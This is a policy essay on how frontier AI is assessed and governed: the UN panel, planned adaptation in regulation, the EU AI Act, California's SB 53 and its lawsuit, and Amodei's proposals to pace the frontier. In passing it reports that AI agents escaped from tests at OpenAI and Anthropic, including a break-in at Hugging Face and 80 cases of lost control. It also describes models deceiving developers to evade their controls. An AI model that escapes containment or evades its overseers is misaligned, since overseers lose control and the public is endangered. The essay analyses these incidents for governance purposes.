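| UN panel on AI | Reviews of existing research | Yes, beside risks | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | Reviews of research on general-purpose AI | Little | About yearly, with occasional updates |
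| UK AI Security Institute | Its own tests of models | No | As new models arrive |
| IPCC | Reviews of climate research | Yes, including the benefits of cutting emissions | Five to eight years per round |

Governments do not approve the AI panel's text, which is partly why its members could finish a report in about three months. The disadvantage is that no government is committed to the findings. This matters most for the United States, which hosts about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and voted against the panel's appointment.

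### Are they too slow and cautious?

The UN panel has shown that an official body can respond within a couple of months. But Fudan University's appraisal notes that the panel had only a few months for its report and that the data on many subjects were thin. Even a fast report goes out of date quickly, and the panel warns that some of its results on how well AI does research are a minimum, because models have improved since the studies it cites.

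The panel's caution may be a bigger problem than speed. Its co-chair, Maria Ressa, said that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This protects the panel from accusations of alarmism, and agreement among 40 scientists from 37 countries is hard to dismiss as one country's opinion. But early warnings rarely have consensus. Suppose 12 of the 40 members saw signs of a new danger and the rest were unsure. A report limited to consensus findings would omit the danger, although the concern of 12 experts would be a good reason to investigate.

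The panel can avoid this by reporting disagreements, which its mandate allows. It does so for the economy, citing forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if AI automates nearly everything. It gives no comparable range for catastrophic risks. Publishing the range of its members' estimates would be more informative than saying that such outcomes are possible, provided readers understood how little evidence supports the estimates.

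### Dependence on companies and governments

A body that only reviews research cannot see what companies keep private. The UN panel admits that government experts mainly receive the test results developers choose to share, and that assurance of safety therefore depends largely on developers' goodwill. Benefits are also hard to measure, because companies hold most of the data on how people use AI. The panel wants developers to give national statistics offices more access to this data, while protecting privacy, so that countries can measure AI's effects on jobs, wages and productivity.

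Testing institutes get closer to the evidence, but a company that dislikes their conclusions may be less willing to give them access next time. OTA was similarly vulnerable because Congress could close it. The UN panel's future depends on governments, because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue its mandate in a review during the session starting in September 2027. The panel also relies on donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for much of its early work, and Fudan University's appraisal points out that a few rich donors are supporting a body meant to serve the whole world.

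The United States representative made a different complaint, saying the country would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection of members as opaque, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The UN replies that three of its agencies independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel has no authority over AI, so no country is ceding any to it. The worry about influence is more reasonable, but disclosure rules and published procedures, as Britain requested, would address it better than abandoning the panel. Readers need to know about members' commercial interests as well as national ones, since the panel includes the founder of Alibaba Cloud.

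### Do these bodies duplicate one another?

Many organisations now assess AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* argues that responsibility within the UN is so scattered that nobody would be in charge if something went wrong. Its author, who formerly worked at the OECD, would prefer a new international agency. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that in November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to create a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within the next year.

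Several assessments of the same subject can be useful as checks on one another, but the two international reports on AI are less independent than they might appear. Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the safety report for some of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma and the reliance on developers' goodwill. Agreement between the two on these points is therefore not separate confirmation.

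The UN panel adds wider participation and a fuller account of benefits. According to UN figures it cites, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and most governments lack the staff to test frontier models themselves. A health ministry in one of these countries may find evidence about translation errors and local clinics more useful than another review of cyberattacks. The British institute is better placed than the panel to find faults in a new model. Their work would overlap less if the institutes supplied test results and the panel explained what those results mean for countries that cannot run the tests.

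### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects to the panel's claim that its work is purely scientific. He argues that choosing what to call an opportunity or a risk is a political decision, however carefully the panel then handles the evidence. He thinks the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as necessary and inevitable. The panel warns that a few companies hold too much power, yet it also promotes wider use of AI, which may make more countries depend on those companies.

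This criticism is partly right. If a clinic adopts a foreign company's AI and diagnoses more patients correctly, the panel can measure the improvement. But its forty experts have no special authority to decide whether the improvement makes up for the country's new dependence on that company, because that is a question of values. The panel does warn that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards. It also describes how models that people can download and adapt might reduce this problem while making misuse harder to prevent.

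An assessment that left out benefits would also be biased, since readers would see only reasons to restrict the technology. The panel could instead borrow from the Danish conferences and ask groups of citizens in several countries which outcomes they value before its experts choose what to measure. People in a country with few doctors might accept more dependence on a foreign company than people who already have good clinics, and reporting this difference would help both groups.

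## What would make an assessment lead to action?

The UN panel and the parliamentary offices can publish findings, but others must act on them. Officials who face uncertain evidence and determined lobbying have good reasons to wait. Lawmakers can make waiting harder by deciding in advance what action a finding will trigger and what happens if nobody produces one.

### Devices that tie findings to decisions

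Committing in advance to act at a threshold works because people agree on the action before they know whose product it will stop. The commitment fails if the people it binds can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied promise to pause. Measurement error can also defeat it. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards once it scores 70 on a test of biological skill, and its true score is 72. If the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, a single test will score the model below 70 about one time in three. A developer that runs the test three times and reports only the lowest result will report a score below 70 about 72% of the time. An outsider therefore needs to run the test, or at least see every result.

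If a permit expires, the maker has to come back with current evidence to keep selling the product, whereas a permanent permit lets the product stay on sale while officials argue. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a related scheme for medicines called adaptive licensing. Regulators approve a drug earlier than usual, but conditionally and only for patients with a favourable balance of benefit and risk. They then follow those patients through registries and health records and adapt the licence to what they learn.

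Regulators can undermine an expiry date by extending it. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the scientific review was late, so the European Commission extended the approval by a year and then renewed it for ten. The law allows such extensions when the delay isn't the company's fault. That is fair to the company, but it keeps an approval from expiring when the regulator is slow. Regulators would probably also extend the approval of an AI model that hospitals depended on.

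Requiring companies to report incidents gives officials evidence that the companies might prefer to keep to themselves. How useful the reports are depends heavily on what counts as an incident. If airlines had to report only crashes, investigators would not hear about two aircraft that nearly collided, and would lose the chance to fix the cause before anyone died. A very broad definition also causes problems, because an office with ten staff and 50,000 reports a year will miss important ones.

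When evidence about safety is poor, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A 1976 US law on toxic chemicals required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to show that a chemical already on the market posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The EPA spent ten years on the case against asbestos and banned most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. Farber, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, calls this chemical-by-chemical approach "hopelessly inadequate" and prefers the EU's REACH regulation, which makes companies register safety data before they can sell a chemical.

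Companies that bear the burden of proof can meet it with poor data. European regulators have found many REACH registrations incomplete. For general-purpose AI, no amount of testing can prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe. A law that puts the burden on developers must therefore also say how much evidence is enough, or it amounts to a ban.

### Planned adaptation in US regulation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that used such devices. A programme qualified if officials had committed in advance to re-examining a rule and somebody gathered new evidence for them to use. The researchers searched records of past reforms and asked lawyers and officials for examples. Of the 32 initiatives they found, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five qualified.

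They dropped more than half of the 32 programmes, either because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because the changes were minor. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes either changed rules or studied their effects, but did not do both. The highway safety agency, for example, produced a series of reports on its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used a report to revise a rule.

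The five remaining programmes cover air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress requires EPA to review its standards for six common pollutants every five years. EPA's research staff summarise the science, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials decide whether to recommend a new standard. EPA has repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Still, it completed reviews for all six pollutants and changed many standards, tightening some and loosening others.

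Congress also paid for ten years of research on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. EPA had started by regulating visible smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles did more harm, so EPA moved the standard to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean air rules provide about three-quarters of the benefits of all US regulation, and that controlling particles provides about 90% of that, or roughly two-thirds of the total.

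Accidents, rather than a fixed schedule, prompt reviews of aircraft safety. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to adopt them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's proposed remedy. The board has since made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

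McCray and colleagues note that in all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. Where planned adaptation exists, the push for it usually came from outside the regulator. Agencies worry that revising a rule makes them look weak, and that companies will not comply with a rule that may soon change. The researchers also guess that companies value stable rules more than good ones, and that campaigners fear losing if the argument starts again, which would explain why neither group lobbies for reviews.

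The survey was informal and did not test whether programmes without these features did worse, so it cannot show that the features caused the success. It is better evidence that promises of review are usually not kept. Even good programmes can decline when they lose funding. Reviewers updated the nutrition standards for people about every five years until the programme lost its core funding in 1995, and only occasionally after that.

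Interest in the idea has grown since then. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) covers a 2016 meeting on applying it to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. But the later history of the particle standard shows that a scheduled review can force officials to make a decision without making them follow the evidence. In 2018 EPA disbanded the group of particle specialists who were helping with its review, and in 2020 it left the annual limit for the finest particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. It cut the limit to 9 in 2024, under the next president. In November 2025, after another change of government, it asked a court to strike down the new limit.

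### A monitoring plan for open AI models

NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, applied similar thinking to AI in July 2024. President Biden had asked it to weigh the risks and benefits of powerful models whose weights anyone can download. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting these models or to rule out ever restricting them. It considered restricting or promoting them, but chose to keep monitoring them and build the capacity to respond.

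Under the plan, officials collect evidence on risks and benefits, evaluate it against indicators and thresholds, and then act if necessary, for example by restricting access to a model's weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so officials would have to act before publication. They might get some warning, because the best open models usually trail the best closed ones. Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability, open models are nine months behind, and a new restriction takes six months to adopt. Officials then have three months to decide. If the gap shrinks to five months, the restriction will come too late even if they decide on the first day.

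NTIA left the thresholds to be set later and warned that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that led to the report. The new administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models and set no threshold for restricting them. Government testers later examined some Chinese open models, so part of the first two steps survived, but not the third, which would have taken the report's plan beyond monitoring.

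### What can the European Union do?

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order its provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce their risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents.

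The first important case concerns the AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and received replies on 24 November. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say it plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

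The companies may argue that the AI Act exempts research on models that are not yet on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission can act only after containment has failed. It may be able to act earlier, because companies with powerful models on the market must also assess risks that arise from developing them. Nobody has tested either argument in court.

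### State law and California's lawsuit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York passed a similar law that requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law gives officials general power to stop a company from training a model.

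SB 53's definition of a reportable incident also leaves a lot out. Most of its categories require death, injury or other catastrophic harm. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the remaining category could have required OpenAI to report it. That category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

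A framework that a company writes for itself can also be undemanding. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. The state can then enforce the SB 53 framework, while the company makes its main risk decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state claims, under general laws, that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing, in breach of the Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Bonta calls the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains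 that these are cases in which, by OpenAI's own count, it lost control of agents during tests, rather than 80 confirmed attacks.

In its nuisance claim, the state asks a court to weigh benefits against risks, arguing that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The fines would be trivial for OpenAI. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 80 violations by each of the two named companies would total $400,000. The state's other demands matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that it wants a judge to order the company to change its practices.

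OpenAI replies that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the case. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence, but it usually starts after the harm and can take years. California also has a financial interest in the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped to turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, but a regulator with such an interest has a reason to be lenient.

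### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that now has 1,171 signatures. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but does not ask for a pause. The signatories include senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, but they disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because planning is better than reacting in a panic. The letter's main weakness is that it proposes no particular tool and does not say who would use it.

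Anthropic's chief executive gave more detail in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the Hugging Face agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. Under the plan, outside evaluators would first work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, as supervisors do at some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

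*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a US law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law's main powers. Regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety. The essay suggests no figures for these thresholds.

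Anthropic has meanwhile postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, and has promised to try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates what such measures would achieve, using a model built by the AI Futures Project:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
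| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60–90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

The postponement does so little because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. These figures are very uncertain, but the ranking is plausible because a waiting period acts directly on the process that speeds up development. Lifland wants longer waits, and would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on capability thresholds. He also thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, which probably requires a deal with China.

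The most common objection is that Anthropic would benefit. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes compulsory evaluators as a way to raise rivals' costs, and criticizes Amodei for not explaining the 6-to-12-month forecast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when it asked everyone to slow down. The proposed law partly answers both, since it would exempt smaller companies and let a public agency make the decisions. But a company that grew large enough to compete would face costs that Anthropic had already absorbed.

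The evaluators' independence is harder to guarantee. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with that much to lose may be slow to deliver bad news. Funding evaluations through a levy on all frontier developers, and having a public agency choose the evaluators, would remove this conflict of interest. Evaluators also need a legal right of access, because Mowshowitz writes that companies have withheld some of the access they promised in order to protect their trade secrets.

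### A register, a UN agency, a ban or a compact

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, proposes a public register of training runs. It would let outsiders see who was building large models before the models were released. Regulators would also need something similar to enforce a cap on computing power. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report very large runs to the government, though not to the public, until President Trump revoked it. The main objection to a register is that it only provides information. It could also reveal commercial plans, and it would miss improvements that companies make without a large training run.

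Proposals at the UN level would go further. In 2025 an expert panel convened by a council of former General Assembly presidents recommended a global observatory for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It also recommended a system for certifying safe models, a framework treaty and a study of whether to create a UN agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has separately called for an international standards body for new models. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft endorsed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

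Supporters of an agency often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what countries do with nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they cannot judge an AI model's abilities from outside a data centre. They could count chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers. The agency would still have only the powers that governments gave it, and the two countries with the leading AI companies would have to let its inspectors in.

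A ban would settle the question by law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 4 September, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. The usual objection, which Amodei shares, is that authoritarian countries would build the technology first. Officials also could not confirm that a model was superintelligent until somebody had trained it. The law would therefore have to forbid something they could observe earlier, such as training with computing power above a set limit. That limit might stop harmless systems or miss dangerous ones that stay below it.

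Britain has chosen a milder approach. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20, a group of large economies, works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so the compact will probably be either vague or hard to agree on. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which could leave Britain without binding rules during the talks.

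### Opposition in Washington

All of these plans would be much weaker without the United States. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

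The administration prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, although it allows for governments to make its measures law later.

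If governments don't set a pace for development, companies might try to agree on one, but US antitrust law is an obstacle. Competitors who jointly limit what they produce usually break the law, and an agreement to slow development closely resembles such a limit. Good intentions are unlikely to excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule against competitive bidding by engineers and refused to consider their argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

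Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival companies could discuss joint limits. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that the leaders' public statements already amounted to an illegal agreement. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse.

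Their suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could protect the leaders' profits as well as the public. But an uncontrolled race can be avoided without a waiver. Companies may legally ask for regulation together, and if a law sets the pace, they do not need to agree on one. Officials could also let them share safety research and incident reports while forbidding any discussion of prices, customers or launch dates.

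### Who sees, who weighs and who can stop?

The existing powers and the proposals differ most in how they answer these three questions:

| Power or proposal | Who sees the data? | Who weighs benefits? | Who can stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Commission, when it chooses a response | Nobody directly; the Commission can remove a model from the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, in part | Developer | Nobody |
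| White House accord | Developer and its auditor | Developer | Developer |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's proposed law | Embedded evaluators and a public agency | Mainly the developer; the agency judges whether risk is acceptable | Government |
| Public register | Everyone, for basic facts | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| UN observatory or agency | Depends on what members agree to share | Member governments | Member governments, unless a treaty gives the agency power |
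| Ban on superintelligence | Whoever enforces it | Legislators, once | Government |
| Manchester Compact | Governments and independent checkers, on terms still to be agreed | Each government | Each government, under its own laws |

The middle column is the weakest because most of these schemes say little about how to measure what people would lose from a delay. An agency that could block a model would face strong pressure from the developer, who would cite the model's benefits, and the agency would have no estimate of its own to compare. Lifland expects such decisions to involve contested judgement calls, but he still supports giving the government the power to block models because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own risks and benefits.

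Amodei's proposed law comes closest to the pattern McCray and colleagues found in programmes that worked. Evaluators would gather the evidence, a separate agency would decide, and Congress would impose the arrangement from outside. Under the accord, by contrast, the company chooses its auditor and decides what to do about the findings.

The stage at which a power applies also matters, because the Hugging Face attack came mainly from an unreleased model. Amodei's proposed law would cover models during training and internal use, and so could a ban that limited training itself, but Congress has passed neither.
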